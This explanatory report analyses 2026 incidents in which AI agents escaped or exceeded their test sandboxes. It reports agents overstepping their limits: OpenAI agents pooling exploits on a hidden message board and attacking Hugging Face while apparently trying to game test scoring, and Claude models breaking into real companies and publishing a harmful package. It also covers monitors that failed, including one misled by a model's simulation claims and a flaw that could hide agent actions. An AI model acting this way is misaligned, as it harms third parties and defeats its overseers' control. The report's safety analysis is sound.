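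In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic describes the change as "a steady accumulation of trust", though it adds that some users may just be replacing a default setting they never liked. It also suggests that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It bases this partly on tests of how difficult a task a model can complete, which don't measure how safely the model works. An agent that can complete a five-hour task may still follow a hostile instruction it finds while working.

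The rise in interruptions is some evidence that users aren't simply being careless. A user who watches the whole task may notice more than a user who clicks through a series of small requests. But part of the rise may occur only because users who have turned approval off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step, while those who approve every step can refuse it when the agent asks. Interrupting also works only if the damage is slow or reversible, as with a badly written function but not a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

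A user's own good record with an agent does not prove that it is safe either. By the rule of three, a user whose 750 sessions all went well can rule out only a rate of harm above about 0.4 percent per session. Even that bound assumes the next session will be like the earlier ones. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who distrusted the agent had more reason to stop using it.

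Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93 percent of permission requests, but this rate alone doesn't show whether they read them carefully. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous request will have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than if they had approved them all. Researchers could test users' attention by planting harmless but clearly improper requests and comparing how many new and experienced users catch. Without such a test, the figures show that trust rises with experience, but not whether the evidence justifies that trust.

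Anthropic has since added an automatic mode in which a separate program blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Replacing a tired reviewer with a program can increase the safety margin if the program catches more dangerous actions than the reviewer did. Anthropic later ran this program on records of three break-ins by its own models and found that it would have blocked two of them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

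AI developers test how well a new model can break into computers so they can decide what safeguards it needs. They turn off many of the usual protections during these tests, because otherwise the results would understate the model's ability. They then depend on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from real targets.

OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had set up a shared message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

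Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, so the attack did not improve their scores.

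An incident like this has three plausible explanations. The company may have relaxed a safeguard after earlier tests caused no problems, an unchanged safeguard may have become inadequate as models grew more capable, or someone may have set up the system incorrectly.

OpenAI's account mostly supports the second explanation, that the models had outgrown the safeguards. The company had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown software weaknesses. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". Hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries also strained the sandbox much more than the same number working alone would have.

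This explanation is also fairly comfortable for OpenAI, because it attributes the failure to surprising ability. But the company had several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the responders on call advised that stopping it was not required.
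- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared server.

OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20. The leaders who handled the July 5 alarm had not understood the importance of the message board, much as the officials who approved Challenger's launch had not known the recent history of the seals.

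OpenAI also had monitoring programs that it did not use on these tests. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and OpenAI was already using them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

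Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe a time when the company monitored such tests and then stopped, so the incident does not meet the conditions for success-driven erosion. The absence of earlier incidents could still have persuaded OpenAI that these tests did not need the monitors it used elsewhere.

The decision to let the test continue on June 27 is the best place to look for such complacency, but OpenAI has not published its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned repairs were outside the scope of their investigation. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, though they describe the agents as often unreliable.

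### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. One model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognizing that its target was a real company. Another, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

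The reports strongly support a configuration error as the explanation in this case. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests. The models did not have to get past a barrier to reach the internet.

A configuration error is most dangerous when no other safeguard can catch it. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for the rest it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward.

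Random sampling often misses rare events. Anthropic's first search found harmful access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Reviewers who checked a random 1 percent of those runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six, and checking 10 percent would have raised the chance to about 47 percent. These are this report's own calculations, and they assume that a reviewer would recognize the problem on seeing it.

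The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic's tests had wrongly appeared to be safely contained for about three months. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had contacted by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. The office of US Rep. Casar objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic then found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

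These cases strengthen Rehberger's argument because they show that a company may not know whether its record is free of attacks. Unlike a bridge collapse, an agent's entry into a stranger's database may go unnoticed and leave the apparent run of successes unbroken.

More capable models probably also made the open connection more dangerous. When Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025, it used a set of 40 challenges and a much weaker model. The same mistake would have done less harm with a model that could not break into a real company. Anthropic acknowledges that a test range full of fictional targets may look low-risk, and that it must reconsider that judgment as capabilities grow. It does not attribute its reliance on a single layer of defense to earlier tests without incidents, and it has not explained why it relied on one layer for so long.

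At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed that view after its researchers replayed parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 generally kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued in most of the replays, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. The models' judgment had been another layer of protection, and it was weaker than the company had thought.

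Anthropic's training work shows clearer evidence of fading caution. Automated monitors flagged training tasks that rewarded cheating or had no honest solution, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. That resembles acclimatization, but the reviewers were also overloaded. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use.

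### Incidents with less evidence

In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not another mistaken connection. It remains unclear whether the limits on what the model could do online were adequate, and Anthropic's published assessment does not cover the case.

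In September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that one group found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Another found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The evaluator Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the education department's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. It is unclear from OpenAI's public statements whether it had loosened any restrictions on these agents, so the incidents are weak evidence for any of the three explanations.

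There is better evidence for a separate incident that month, in which a research model in training gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. It also reports that OpenAI's review since July had led the company to notify more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. As at Anthropic, many more incidents had occurred before July than were known at the time.

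### Pauses and resumptions

If failure restores safety margins, the companies should have added safeguards after these incidents. Both did so within weeks, and both stopped some of their work while they made changes.

| Pause began | Company | What it paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | Running again by August 31 |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks | Most running again by August 31, some still awaiting review |
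| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Some work resuming by August 26, with the largest run still on hold |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on October 1 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next flagship model | Postponed to January 2027 |

According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI also moved staff to safety work during its first pause. It began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the responders let the test continue after confirming that something unusual was happening.

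Anthropic built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, stops the task and alerts a person. The company also asked outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is closed, confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may attack. These rules address specific ways the earlier tests failed, so engineers can check whether a new test follows them.

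The second OpenAI incident came about two months after the first. The earlier repairs had not prevented a new configuration error, but the monitoring seems to have worked better. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a monitoring model detected the September incident. OpenAI later introduced the Control Room, a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models are blocked until it works again. Research tasks in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety justification.

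The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used part of it to have teams of agents attack its sandboxes. The agents found ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate with one another, and the company repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving the company's frontier training into offline environments.

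Like a load test on a bridge, this exercise measured the margin directly, but only against attackers about as capable as those in the test, so OpenAI will need to repeat it for each stronger model. METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

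In Anthropic's checks, its new blocking program reliably caught the behavior in the July incidents. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. A second safeguard adds less margin than it seems to if the same false belief can defeat both.

Some of the new caution began without a public failure. In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. By the company's own account, this effort overlooked the tests, especially those run by outside partners. It restored safety margin only against the dangers the company had considered, which did not include the one the incidents exposed.

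Anthropic also said that the training delay it announced in November was not a response to an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. OpenAI's decision to give up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution than a promise to be careful, because holding back a finished model costs a company revenue.

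By December most of the paused work had resumed, and the demand on the new safeguards was growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September. The median researcher's daily use of AI agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62 percent from September to October, though September use may have been unusually low because of the pause. The two increases are also not directly comparable, since one good monitor can cover any number of agents.

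In early December, OpenAI also widened access to its Astra models by making them available in SpaceX's programming tool Grok Build, under an agreement with SpaceX. This reversed an earlier plan to withdraw its models from the tool. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the company cited stronger terms of use and improvements to its own safeguards. OpenAI did not cite the absence of another incident as a reason for the change.
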